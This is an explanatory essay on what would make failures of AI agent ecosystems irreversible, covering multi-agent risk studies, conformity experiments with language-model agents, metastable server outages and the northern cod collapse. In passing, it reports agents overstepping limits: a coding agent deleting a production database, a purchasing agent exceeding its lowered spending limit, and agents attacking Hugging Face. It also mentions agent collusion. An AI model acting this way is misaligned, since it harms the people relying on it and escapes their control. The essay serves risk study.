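# What Would Make a Failure of an AI Agent Ecosystem Irreversible

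## What would it mean for a failure of many AI agents to be irreversible?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as code, browsers, email or payments. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The model plans a step, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which plans the next step. An agent booking a trip might search for flights, fill in a form, pay, and put the dates in a calendar.

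An agent ecosystem is a large number of agents, usually from several developers and operators, that act on one another or on shared systems such as a codebase, a market or a network. Agents increasingly encounter other agents, even when nobody has planned it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government that drew on conversations with a selection of companies, found that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare outside programming in mid-2026. But agents that work for different people in the same company can already meet through shared documents, calendars and code, and consumers' own agents have started to use customer services. Since January 2026, some Australian bank customers have been able to authorise an agent to complete card purchases for them.

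Checking agents one at a time is not enough once they affect one another. An emergent failure comes from interaction among agents, not from a fault in any one of them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures of interaction into miscoordination, where agents with the same goal get in each other's way; conflict, where agents with different goals reach an outcome that leaves some of them worse off than necessary; and collusion, where agents cooperate although people wanted them to compete. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) looks only at agents that a single organisation configures and controls, and still finds ways for the group to fail. For instance, agents built on similar models share the same blind spots, and agents that tend to agree with one another can reach a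 false consensus.

Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an older language model, on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle. They trained another on Indian rules, under which cars pull over to the left. When they put both on the same simulated road, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. The sample is small, and a modern agent with information about which country it was in would presumably cope. Still, studying either model alone would not have revealed the fault, because each followed its own rules correctly.

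None of this requires a group of agents to have a goal of its own. Hammond and colleagues discuss that stronger idea separately and call it speculative. In February 2025 they knew of no case among advanced agents, but this was before OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026.

The driving failure is also easy to correct by telling both models which side to use. So a failure can be fully emergent and last only until someone notices it. Something other than emergence must make some failures permanent.

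### Irreversible harm and irreversible states

People use "irreversible" to mean two different things. Suppose an agent deletes a company's customer database, as a Replit coding agent once did to a live production database. If the company has a copy from the night before, an engineer can perform a rollback, which restores the system to an earlier saved state. The database is back by the afternoon, missing a day's entries.

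Now suppose that the agent emails the database to a stranger instead. The company's systems keep running normally, and a rollback would not help because the stranger would still have a copy. The company can change any passwords in the file, but it can't change its customers' medical histories.

An irreversible harm is a loss to particular people that nobody can make good, most plainly a death. An irreversible state is a condition of a whole system that nobody can bring back to working order. One often occurs without the other. A hospital may fix a fault in its scheduling agents within the hour, but nobody can bring back a patient who died because of it. Conversely, a market full of agents could settle permanently into a wasteful arrangement that does nobody much harm on any given day.

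Irreversible harms are common, and if they were enough to make a failure irreversible, every fatal car crash would be an irreversible failure of the road system. In an irreversible state, the harm continues. A fault that does 1 unit of harm a day and takes a month to fix does about 30 units in total. If it can't be fixed, it does 365 units a year for as long as people depend on the system. Harms can also add up to an irreversible state, for example if everyone who knows how to run a plant dies.

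### From self-recovery to no recovery

Some faults clear up by themselves, some can't be repaired by anyone, and others fall in between. A hypothetical case in Reid and colleagues' 2026 report helps distinguish them. A few companies sell near-identical insurance, and most customers shop through agents. One company cuts its price slightly. This price cut is the trigger, meaning the event that starts the failure rather than whatever keeps it going. A crowd of agents switches to that company at once, the company raises its price in response to the surge, and the agents all move to the next-cheapest seller, which raises its price in turn.

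The prices might return to normal without outside intervention once the trigger has gone, which would be self-recovery. If they don't, someone has to step in, and the return to normal becomes an assisted recovery. If all the trading happens on one marketplace, its operator can pause it, as stock exchanges do when prices move too fast. If the agents deal directly with each insurer's website, then the insurers, the agents' developers and maybe a regulator have to agree on something like a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its purchase, and each of them has to keep to it. An irreversible failure is one that no combination of these parties can repair, and it is hard to picture insurance shopping getting that far.

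These steps correspond roughly to three settings for agents that Reid and colleagues distinguish. In the simplest, one organisation governs every agent and can act alone. In a federated setting, several organisations share an agreed set of rules, and each gives up some control. In an open environment, nobody has the authority to set rules for everyone or order a shutdown. Repairing a failure tends to require more parties as the setting becomes more open. The correspondence is loose, though, because a company that controls all its agents but keeps no backups can suffer greater permanent losses than a thousand unrelated parties whose agents return to normal without intervention.

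*Absorbing phase transition in a queueing model of coupled adaptive agents* (2026) simulates how often collapsed agents recover with and without intervention. In 140 runs with the same settings, pairs of agents that adapt to each other stayed up 93 times, collapsed 45 times, and ended in between twice. None of the 45 collapsed pairs recovered by itself, but 16 recovered when the way the agents decide was changed halfway through. Pairs that had the new way of deciding from the beginning never collapsed, so the change prevented every collapse but reversed only about a third of them. The model is far too abstract for those percentages to carry over to real agents, but it shows that a measure that prevents collapse may not reverse it. The paper describes the collapse as "irreversible without intervention", which is a much weaker claim than that nothing could reverse it.

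### Irreversible for whom, and by when

Here, a failure is irreversible when no available actor or group of actors can restore comparable function within a stated period at a cost they could bear. A claim of irreversibility that leaves out the actors, the function, the period or the cost can be true on one reading and false on another.

Whether a failure is irreversible depends partly on who is trying to reverse it. Reid and colleagues use the term "cross-boundary irreversibility" for cases where an agent commits its owner to a deal with another organisation, or passes data to it, and the owner can no longer undo the step alone. In their example, a company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000, notices during the negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new one. The buyer can't reverse the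 purchase alone, but the buyer, the seller and the marketplace's dispute process may be able to reverse it together after a week of correspondence. For the leaked database, there may be no group that can reverse the failure, because even if the recipient cooperates, nobody can be sure that no further copy exists.

Whether a failure is irreversible also depends on how much time is allowed for recovery. A payment network that needs three days to come back has failed irreversibly for anyone who must buy medicine tomorrow, but not for a central bank. Given centuries, almost anything short of extinction might recover, so the standard needs a time limit. Scale matters too. Agents that bankrupt a small firm do permanent damage to the firm and almost none to the economy. The largest-scale failure is existential catastrophe, a loss from which humanity as a whole could not recover. Finally, "comparable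 function" means that the replacement need not be a replica. If a ruined marketplace gives way to another that serves the same buyers and sellers equally well, the failure was reversible even though the original company is gone.

Irreversibility is also hard to observe. People can see that a system has stayed broken so far and that the remedies they tried did not work. But calling the failure irreversible is a claim about every remedy available to them, including those nobody has thought of. Evidence for that claim therefore has to include a mechanism that explains why repair would fail.

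### Four candidate mechanisms

Four conditions could plausibly supply that reason in an agent ecosystem.

- Destroyed corrective capacity. Corrective capacity is the tools, access, people, knowledge and authority needed to notice a failure and undo it, and a failure that takes these away removes its own remedy. It can also drain away without any dramatic event, which is the concern of *From Emergence to Reversibility* (2026), where the example is a group of logistics agents that must keep, through every update, an authorised way for people to stop deliveries into a closed region.
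- Physical damage. Software comes back from a copy, but somebody has to manufacture, ship and install a new transformer or pump.
- An entrenched new equilibrium. People and agents adapt to a bad arrangement until leaving it alone is costly for each of them, even if all would gain by leaving together; the usual name for this is lock-in.
- Lost shared infrastructure. Many parties depend on common systems, such as registries that establish who an agent works for, and no single party could rebuild them. Everyone's private backups may then be intact and of little use.

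These conditions come in degrees, and they combine. Repairing a wrecked substation is routine while there are spare parts, engineers and working phones. It is much harder if the phones are down and agents replaced the engineers long ago. Whether a failure is permanent depends far more on these conditions than on the size of its trigger, which can be as small as a price cut or a bad update.

### Why permanence matters beyond the size of the loss

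A permanent loss tends to be large because it lasts longer. It also takes away the chance to act on what people find out later, which a tally of damage leaves out. Two economics papers established this second point in 1974. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land when nobody yet knows how much the wilderness will be worth. Claude Henry, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, reached much the same result.

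For example, a company could delegate some of its work to AI agents and gain 10 this year. Next year it would either gain another 10, with probability 0.9, or lose 120, with probability 0.1, and by then it would know which.

| Choice | This year | Next year, good case (0.9) | Next year, bad case (0.1) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate now, can undo it | 10 | 10 | 0 | 19 |
| Delegate now, cannot undo it | 10 | 10 | −120 | 7 |
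| Wait a year, then decide | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 |

A company that can undo the decision pulls out in the bad case and expects 10 + 9 = 19. A company that can't undo it has to bear the loss and expects 10 + 9 − 12 = 7. The second company does better to wait, because it can still delegate next year once it knows more, and that is worth 9. It would miss this if it compared the 7 only with never delegating, which is worth 0. Arrow and Fisher called the extra value of keeping a choice open in order to learn "quasi-option value". In this example it is the whole 9, since a company that waited and learned nothing would face an average return of −3 next year and would stay out.

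An irreversible choice can still be the best one. If the possible loss is L instead of 120, delegating permanently is worth 19 − 0.1L, which is better than waiting whenever L is below 100. Between 100 and 190, the company should wait, even though delegating looks worthwhile in the naive comparison with 0. Above 190, delegating is worth less than 0, so the company should stay out even by the naive comparison. L can also represent the cost of getting out. If the company could repair the damage for 60, delegating now would be worth 13 and there would be no reason to wait. The definition of irreversibility therefore needs to include the cost of reversal.

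The argument also assumes, less securely, that a company learns something by waiting. If the only way to find out whether agents are safe is to use them, the company learns nothing by waiting, and delegating now is the better choice, with an expected value of 7. The obvious solution is a pilot. Suppose the company delegates a tenth of the work this year, cannot undo that tenth, and expands only if all goes well. The pilot's gains and losses are a tenth as large, so the expected total is 1 + 9 − 1.2 = 8.8, nearly as good as waiting with free information.

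A successful pilot may be weaker evidence of safety for agents than for most technologies, because an emergent failure can depend on how many agents there are and whom they interact with. Hammond and colleagues point out that adding agents can abruptly change how a system behaves, and that developers still tested their systems mostly in isolation. A pilot with ten agents could go well and reveal almost nothing about how ten thousand would behave.

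The company in the example also bears the full loss from its mistake, whereas in an ecosystem much of the loss would fall on other people. If the company bore only a tenth of the 120, it would value irreversible delegation at 17.8 and waiting at 9, so it would delegate even if it calculated correctly. Its competitors would have the same incentive. Hammond and colleagues expect private actors to do too little about risks with this structure, and they suggest that governments may have to support some of the infrastructure for reducing them, such as tools for monitoring agents and reporting incidents.

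## Why might a system stay broken after the cause is gone?

A canoe is stable both upright and upside down, so when a big enough wave triggers a capsize, the canoe stays upside down after the water calms. Someone has to push it upright, which makes this a case of assisted recovery.

Many systems have two stable states separated by a tipping point. If a system is pushed past that point, it drifts to the second state instead of returning to the first. Such a system shows hysteresis, meaning its state depends on its history as well as on present conditions, so undoing the cause may not undo the effect. The textbook example is an iron bar that stays magnetic after someone switches off the coil around it. Ecologists call this kind of jump in a whole ecosystem a regime shift. *Catastrophic Shifts in Ecosystems* (Scheffer et al., 2001) made the idea prominent, with examples such as clear lakes that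 turn murky.

Groups of AI agents can also have a second stable state. The clearest evidence comes from experiments simple enough to work through by hand.

### A wrong majority that holds itself in place

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of language-model agents that each hold one of two opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". At every step, the program picks one agent at random, shows it the other agents' opinions, and prompts it to say which opinion it supports. The answer replaces the agent's old opinion. The agents keep no memory of earlier steps, and the prompt does not include their own last answer. In the main experiments, each group had 50 agents running on the same model. The study covered nine models and one hundred pairs of opinions, on topics from abortion and gun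 control to pizza versus pasta.

Some groups of agents reached the same opinion wherever they started. Agents running on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, always came to favor renewable energy, even when nearly all of them began by favoring fossil fuels. But when the choice was between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", the result depended on the starting split. Evenly split groups consistently moved to self-identification, while virtually every run that started with 90% of agents favoring biological sex classification stayed there.

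Two numbers describe how an agent answers, for almost every model and pair. The first, β, measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. The second, h, is the bias, meaning the model's own leaning towards one of the opinions. Let m be the balance of opinion in the group, which is the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, so that it runs from −1 to 1. The probability that the next agent picks the first opinion is then

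P(m) = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]},

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Physicists use the same formula for the tiny magnets inside a piece of iron, which tend to line up with one another and with any outside field.

If every agent answers with probability P(m), the balance moves towards 2P(m) − 1, which equals tanh[β(m + h)]. The group is therefore at rest when the balance reproduces itself:

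m = tanh[β(m + h)].

Suppose that h is positive, so the model leans towards the first opinion. Can a majority for the second opinion persist anyway? Write x for the size of that wrong majority, so that m = −x. Putting this into the equation and solving for the bias gives

h = x − artanh(x)/β,

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. A wrong majority of size x stands still only if the bias has exactly this value. As x goes up from 0, the right-hand side first rises and then falls (provided that β is above 1). Its slope is 1 − 1/[β(1 − x²)], which is zero at x = √(1 − 1/β). Call that value s. The highest bias at which a wrong majority can stand still is then

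s − artanh(s)/β.

When the bias is above this limit, a wrong majority cannot last, and the group returns to its own leaning. When the bias is below the limit, a wrong majority can hold steady at two sizes. The larger is a stable wrong consensus, and the smaller is the tipping point. If β is 1 or less, the agents follow one another too weakly to sustain a wrong consensus.

For β = 2, s is 0.707 and the limit is 0.707 − 0.881/2, or about 0.27. So a group with a bias of 0.2 can get stuck and a group with a bias of 0.3 can't. The formula for P(m) shows why:

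| Share of the group holding the wrong opinion | Chance that the next agent picks it, bias 0.2 | Chance that the next agent picks it, bias 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94% | 92% |
| 85% | 88% | 83% |
| 75% | 77% | 69% |
| 70% | 69% | 60% |
| 50% | 31% | 23% |

A wrong majority grows when an agent's chance of choosing the wrong option is higher than the share of agents that are already wrong. With a bias of 0.3, this never happens. With a bias of 0.2, it happens when roughly 72% to 94% of agents are wrong. A group of 50 with 37 wrong agents therefore tends to end up with about 47 wrong, while a group with 34 wrong tends to correct itself.

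De Marzo and colleagues fitted β and h for each model and pair and counted how many pairs fell below the limit. The share was more than 60% for Gemma 3 27B and, for the two commercial models, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. They then tested the limit directly on 20 random pairs for each of the nine models, running each pair ten times with 95% of the agents starting on the wrong side. The limit distinguished fairly well between the pairs that stayed wrong and those that recovered.

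These percentages need some care because they count an opinion as "wrong" or "misaligned" whenever it goes against the group's own leaning, even on a matter of taste such as preferring pasta. The two commercial models also ran with little or no reasoning, which is not how anyone would run an agent on a serious task, and rewording the prompt moved some pairs across the limit. However, larger groups (up to 500 agents) tended to have a weaker bias and an equal or stronger pull towards the majority, and larger models mostly followed the majority more than smaller ones from the same family. Both trends make it easier for a group to get stuck.

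### Adding stubborn agents and taking them away

If a group holds the wrong opinion from the start, there is no trigger to remove. To test for hysteresis, De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents, which always state the same opinion, to a group of 50 ordinary agents and later withdrew them. On the gender question, 35 stubborn agents moved the group to an opinion it would not otherwise have chosen, and it kept that opinion after they were withdrawn. On renewable energy, the group returned to its old opinion after the stubborn agents were withdrawn, even though there had been 225 of them, more than four for every ordinary agent.

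They also varied the number of stubborn agents step by step, from 30 on one side to 30 on the other and back again. The group switched at a different point on the way back. Between the two switching points, the group could hold either opinion with the same number of stubborn agents, depending on which side had been stronger before. For some pairs, a stubborn minority of less than 10% was enough to tip the group.

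The paper describes such a shift as irreversible, but its own equations suggest that reversing it can take fewer agents than causing it. With β = 2 and a bias of 0.2, it takes about 20 stubborn agents to push a group of 50 out of its preferred opinion, but only two or three on the other side to bring it back, because the bias makes the first push harder and the second easier. So a group that can't recover alone can still need very little help. The difference shrinks as the bias gets weaker, and with no bias the two pushes take the same number of agents.

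Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, found hysteresis with a different method. Their agents ran on two small models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and considered claims such as a forecast of tomorrow's temperature in Boston. They measured how likely an agent is to accept a claim when some of its ten peers accept it, and how likely an agent that already accepts the claim is to keep it. Then they put 30 agents on a network, added permanent believers until all the other agents accepted the claim, and withdrew the permanent believers. Acceptance stayed complete even after the last permanent believer was withdrawn. The difference between the two phases was largest for the least plausible claims, which were hard to establish but almost as easy to keep as the others.

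However, these agents heard only what their peers believed, and a thermometer reading the next day would have settled the question. The prompt's wording also mattered a lot. Agents told to be highly sceptical never accepted a claim, however many of their peers did, so a group of them would not have got stuck in a false consensus.

### Absorbing states and long-lived states

An absorbing state is one that a system can enter but, by its own dynamics, never leave. A system can leave a long-lived state, but this happens so rarely that nobody is likely to see it. To someone watching for a day, the two look the same. The difference matters for any claim that a failure is permanent, because people could in principle estimate how long a system will take to leave a long-lived state and compare that with how long they can cope with the failure.

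The wrong consensus in the opinion experiments is long-lived. Each agent always has some chance of picking the other opinion, so a lucky run of answers can carry the group back over the tipping point. The time this takes depends heavily on group size. For β = 2 and a bias of 0.2, a rough calculation with the standard formula for such escapes gives something like a hundred rounds for 50 agents and billions for 500, where a round is one update per agent. If each agent answered once a minute, the small group would recover on its own in an afternoon, while the large one would take thousands of years. De Marzo and colleagues call their states metastable, meaning that they last a very long time without being truly permanent.

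A system can also recover slowly without having a second stable state. *Messaging strategies and the emergence of echo chambers in collective decision-making* (2026) models agents that combine their own observations of a changing environment with messages from one another. Under some settings, the group stays locked in an estimate that was right before the environment changed. Under settings just short of those, the group isn't locked in, but it lingers near where the second state would appear and takes much longer to notice the change. Slow recovery is therefore weak evidence that a system is trapped in a second stable state, though it may be a warning that such a trap is close.

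*Absorbing phase transition in a queueing model of coupled adaptive agents* shows that a small change is enough to turn an absorbing state into a long-lived one. None of its 140 simulated pairs of agents recovered without outside help after a collapse. The agents stand for people, not AI systems. Each repeatedly chooses between a private task and a joint activity, such as a meeting, that happens only if both choose it. An agent that turns up alone wastes its time, so each keeps a running estimate of how often the other turns up and becomes less willing to choose the joint activity as that estimate falls.

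In the simplest case, each agent has one private task, worth a random amount between 0 and 1. Let R be the value of a meeting, c the cost of turning up alone, and p the estimated chance that the partner comes. Turning up is worth it when the task's value is below R + c − c/p, so this expression is also the probability of turning up. The estimates stop changing when p = R + c − c/p, or p² − (R + c)p + c = 0. The 140 runs used R = 0.8428 and c = 0.35, for which the solutions are about 0.67 and 0.52. Two agents who each turn up 67% of the time can keep doing so. If the estimates fall below 52%, each agent turns up less often than the other expects, and both estimates drop to zero. If R is below 0.8332 at the same c, the equation has no solution and every pair ends up at zero.

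If the agents follow this rule strictly, zero is an absorbing state. An agent that never offers gives its partner no reason to offer, and neither gets new information. In the model, each agent therefore also offers at random in one step out of a hundred, whatever it expects. This makes recovery possible, but two agents that have stopped offering meet only when both make a random offer in the same step, about once in 10,000 steps. A single meeting hardly changes an estimate built on a long run of refusals.

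One persistent agent is enough to revive a collapsed pair. The intervention that revived about a third of the collapsed pairs made agents account for how their own offers would raise the partner's estimate, and upgrading both agents did no better than upgrading one. In further runs, an agent revived every collapsed pair when it was willing to keep offering for a long time and gave enough weight to the distant future to find this worthwhile. It had to persist for about three quarters of the time over which an agent's memory fades. The paper concludes that every state in the model is recoverable, and that the earlier two-thirds failure rate reflected the agents' impatience.

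The collapses also came with little warning. A classifier that saw the first 10,000 steps of a run barely did better than always guessing the more common outcome. A pair that had cooperated for a long time could still hit a bad stretch that pushed it past the tipping point. This makes it hard to certify a group of agents by watching it behave well for a while.

### Outages that outlast their trigger

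Large computing systems sometimes fail in this way. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) named outages that continue after their trigger has gone because feedback within the system, called a sustaining loop, keeps it overloaded. Brooker (2021) welcomed the paper on his blog but thought it overstated its novelty, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research had long known about such problems. That seems right, and it is reassuring because those fields have had practice in recovering from them.

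A retry storm is the standard example. When a program asks a server for something and gets no answer in time, it usually asks again. This helps if the first request got lost, but if the server is merely slow, every repeat adds to the queue that made it slow. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) simulated a server that could handle 10 requests a second on average and normally received 9.5. Clients waited 9 seconds for an answer and retried up to three times. The load jumped to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, then returned to 9.5. The queue was still full 600 seconds later.

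Once about 100 requests are waiting, a new one has to wait about 10 seconds, but its client gives up after 9. The server stays busy, mostly with requests whose clients have already given up. A request that keeps failing can also arrive four times, so 9.5 new requests a second can become as many as 38. When Alvaro and colleagues cut the new requests to 8 a second after the spike, the queue cleared quickly. The server had handled 9.5 requests a second before the spike, but it needed a lighter load to recover afterwards. This is the same form of hysteresis as in the stubborn agents.

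A shorter queue can remove the bad state altogether. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025) simulated a server with the same capacity and a normal load of only 5 requests a second, whose clients retry after 5 seconds. After a ten-minute surge to 15 requests a second, the server stayed stuck for the remaining half hour when its queue could hold 150 requests, but recovered when the queue could hold only 35. Requests can wait up to 15 seconds in the longer queue, so clients can retry before they get an answer. In the shorter queue they wait at most about 3.5 seconds, so accepted requests are answered in time and retries can't sustain the overload. The shorter queue turns away more requests during the surge, but that seems worthwhile.

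In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that the cause is a cycle among components that would each be stable alone but keep destabilizing one another, and that overload is only a symptom. In a retry storm, clients resend requests that got no answer, and the server works through everything in its queue. Each behavior is sensible, but together they keep the system down. The researchers note that giving original requests priority over retries can prevent the failure, without the delay that comes from making clients wait longer between retries. They also describe an incident on a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept swinging up and down, which the overload theory doesn't explain.

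Agents fit this account well. An agent that retries a failed tool call acts like the impatient client, and one that starts helpers when its work falls behind could make things worse in much the same way.

Whether a retry storm is absorbing or just long-lived depends on the details of the model. *Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) calls a system weakly metastable if some later sequence of inputs can undo the effect of the trigger, and strongly metastable if none can. In its example, a server handles 3 requests per round. When more than 4 requests are waiting, the excess triggers repeats, up to 3 per round. A burst of 4 requests leaves a weakly metastable state, and three rounds without new requests clear it. After a burst of 10, the queue settles at 7. In each round the server removes 3 requests and the excess of 3 triggers 3 repeats, so the queue stays at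 7 forever, even if no new requests arrive.

Alvaro and colleagues, by contrast, prove that a full queue in their model eventually drains with probability 1. The results seem to differ mainly because their clients give up after three retries, while clients in the other model never do. The outage can still be long, because the expected recovery time rises steeply once the queue exceeds about 75 requests. But even the strongly metastable server is stuck only under the inputs its model allows, which are more or fewer requests. The model has no operator who can delete the queue.

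Real systems have needed operators to recover. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations from hundreds of public incident reports, although some reports had too little detail to be sure. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade were metastable. Retries sustained more than half of the 22 incidents. In more than half, engineers shed load, for example by refusing some requests until the system caught up. They also restarted servers, added capacity and reversed recent changes. The outages with a known duration lasted from ten minutes to just over three days, most often between 4 and 10 hours. Amazon Web Services had another metastable failure in October 2025, when parts of the service kept failing for hours after engineers had fixed the original fault.

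Huang and colleagues also explain why companies run systems that can fail like this. Suppose a database can handle 300 requests a second. A cache, which keeps copies of recent answers, can take 90% of the traffic off it, so the company can serve 3,000 requests a second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 reach the database each second. The company could avoid this risk by never serving more than 300, but it would waste most of its capacity on most days. Companies that run agents will also be tempted to accept the risk in order to use that capacity.

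These failures were serious, but all of them were reversible. The sample is a little biased towards that result, because companies tend to write incident reports after they have fixed the problem. Still, a major cloud service that never recovered would be hard to miss.

### What a restart leaves behind

The evidence so far suggests that groups of agents can lose the ability to recover by themselves, but it doesn't show that nobody could repair them. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiments, an operator could stop the program and restart it with opinions evenly split, and the group would return to its own leaning within minutes. The agents only stated opinions, so there would be nothing else to clean up.

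Restarting the agents one at a time would not help, however, because they have no memory to erase. A restarted agent sees the same list of opinions and most likely gives the same answer. With β = 2 and a bias of 0.2, someone would have to reset about a dozen of the 50 agents at once to get the wrong majority below the tipping point. This is easy for a company that runs all 50. If the agents belong to 50 companies, about a dozen companies have to act together, even though resetting any one agent makes no visible difference.

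The experiments don't show whether memory would make agents harder or easier to correct. Banerjee and Moghaddas found that agents that already held a belief were much more likely to keep it than agents without it were to adopt it, which suggests that a record of past commitments would make agents more resistant to change. But an agent that remembers why it used to think otherwise could also change back more quickly.

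Checking beliefs against the world should also help. Coding agents that wrongly agree that a program works can run it. This may not always be enough, since the agents in *Messaging strategies and the emergence of echo chambers in collective decision-making* observed their environment and still got stuck. Their messages reflected estimates that other messages had already distorted. The remedy there would presumably be to give an agent's own observations more weight than other agents' reports, at least some of the time.

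The most serious limit on restarting is that it can restore only what someone has saved. *First-Order Recoverability Collapse in Self-Referential Information Decoders* (van Rooyen, 2026), a single-author preprint, models AI pipelines in which unchecked outputs return as new work. In the model, if each unchecked output leads to one or more further tasks on average, the backlog can sustain itself, and reducing the load from outside doesn't end the collapse. Someone has to check outputs before they go back in, or reset the pipeline. The preprint includes an experiment on a real computing pipeline, but its feedback was built in deliberately, so it is little evidence of how often working systems reach that threshold.

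Resetting such a pipeline restores the model and the last checkpoint, but not decisions that the agents made since then and never recorded. It also can't recall an order that a supplier has already shipped. If the agents wrote their mistaken conclusions into shared files, the restarted agents will read them and may well end up in the same state as the old group. An operator who wants a clean start has to find and clean those files first, including any that belong to other people.

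## Why do some shared resources stay depleted after the damage stops?

An operator can empty an overloaded server's queue in a few minutes, but a depleted fish stock has to regrow from whatever survived. The best-known stock that failed to regrow on schedule is the northern cod, off the east coast of Newfoundland and Labrador in Canada.

### The northern cod

In 1968, fishing fleets caught 810,000 tonnes of northern cod. The stock shrank through the 1970s, recovered briefly in the 1980s and then collapsed. In July 1992, the Canadian government closed the commercial fishery, which put roughly 30,000 people out of work. The government planned to reopen it after two years, but the closure lasted 32 years.

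The spawning stock, the combined weight of fish old enough to breed, reached its lowest point in 1995, three years after the closure. According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026), it grew noticeably between 2010 and 2016, changed little until 2024, and rose from 338,000 to 542,000 tonnes by the start of 2026. The department gives a 70% chance that the stock is now in its "healthy zone", but the 1968 catch weighed more than the entire spawning stock does today.

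Some of this recovery comes from new definitions. The department puts a stock in the "critical zone" when it falls below a set limit, and a new assessment method lowered that limit for northern cod before the fishery reopened in 2024. The department acknowledges that the stock's status has tended to improve more than the amount of fish justifies. Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* goes further and argues that there has been no meaningful increase in cod. That seems a fair criticism of the 2024 decision but too strong now, since in the department's current model the spawning stock nearly doubles between 2022 and 2026. The model leaves out recent tagging data that conflicted with the other evidence, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

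In June 2026, the Canadian government raised the commercial quota for northern cod from 38,000 to 59,000 tonnes, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026). Recreational and foreign catches will bring total removals to more than 65,000 tonnes, according to Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026). If removals are about 64,000 tonnes a year, Fisheries and Oceans Canada projects a 44% chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026, and a 5% chance that it will be back in the critical zone.

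Other Canadian cod stocks have done worse. The northern Gulf of St. Lawrence will have no directed commercial cod fishery until at least 2029. The stock off Newfoundland's south coast was also still in trouble (Ardis, *South Coast Cod Stock Deep in Critical Zone*, 2026). Off southwestern Nova Scotia, the spawning stock was at 24% of the limit in 2025 (Fisheries and Oceans Canada, *4X5Y Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment in 2024*, 2026).

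A fish plant worker who lost their job at 35 when the northern cod fishery closed was 67 when it reopened. The collapse was irreversible for that worker, even though the stock could recover.

### What held the cod back

Fish may breed poorly when there are very few of them, for instance because scattered adults struggle to find mates. Biologists call this an Allee effect, and a standard equation for it is

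dN/dt = rN(N/A − 1)(1 − N/K).

N is the size of the stock, K is the largest stock the environment can support, r sets the speed of change, and A is the critical threshold. When N is below A, the first bracket is negative, so the stock shrinks even if nobody fishes, and if it reaches zero, it stays there.

Suppose K is 100, A is 20 and r is 0.1 per year. A stock of 15 then shrinks by about 0.32 a year (0.1 × 15 × (−0.25) × 0.85 ≈ −0.32), while a stock of 25 grows by about 0.47 a year (0.1 × 25 × 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 0.47).

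| Stock when fishing stops | Initial change per year | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.32 | falls to 1 in about 43 years |
| 22 | +0.17 | reaches 90 in about 35 years |
| 25 | +0.47 | reaches 90 in about 25 years |
| 50 | +3.75 | reaches 90 in about 9 years |

The stock of 22 is recovering, while the stock of 15 will disappear unless someone adds fish to it. Fish counts are so uncertain that it would be very hard to tell the two apart for the first few years.

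The northern cod stock grew after 1995 without restocking, so it can't have been below a fixed threshold of this kind. Such thresholds also seem uncommon in fish. Myers and colleagues (1995), in *Population Dynamics of Exploited Fish Stocks at Low Population Levels*, looked for poor reproduction at low numbers in 128 stocks and found significant evidence in only 3. But they could only study population levels that had occurred, and a threshold might lie lower.

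A changed food web explains the delay better. Capelin, a small fish that is the cod's main food, collapsed in 1991 and has still not returned to its former level. The ocean was also unusually cold at the time. Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimates that natural causes killed cod aged five and over at a rate of about 92% a year at the peak, around 1992–94, and at an average of about 37% a year since 1995. Most of the natural deaths since 2010 have been due to the shortage of capelin. The closure reduced only deaths from fishing, which have been below 5% a year since 2004.

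Food webs can also create a threshold even if the fish breed normally. *Continued Decline of a Collapsed Population of Atlantic Cod Due to Predation-Driven Allee Effects* (Neuenhoff et al., 2019) examines the southern Gulf of St. Lawrence, where grey seals eat cod. The seals have other prey, so their numbers stay high when cod become scarce, and they eat a larger share of the remaining cod.

Finally, people never completely stopped fishing for northern cod. Inshore boats kept fishing in most years of the closure, and reported catches were roughly 10,000 to 13,000 tonnes a year from 2016 to 2023. A healthy stock could easily support this. But in the example above, a stock of 25 grows by less than 2% a year, so catching 2% of it makes it shrink. Northern cod produced almost no surplus between 2017 and 2024, so there was little room for any catch. People were catching so few fish by then that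 a lack of food was probably the bigger problem.

### Stocks and lakes that do recover

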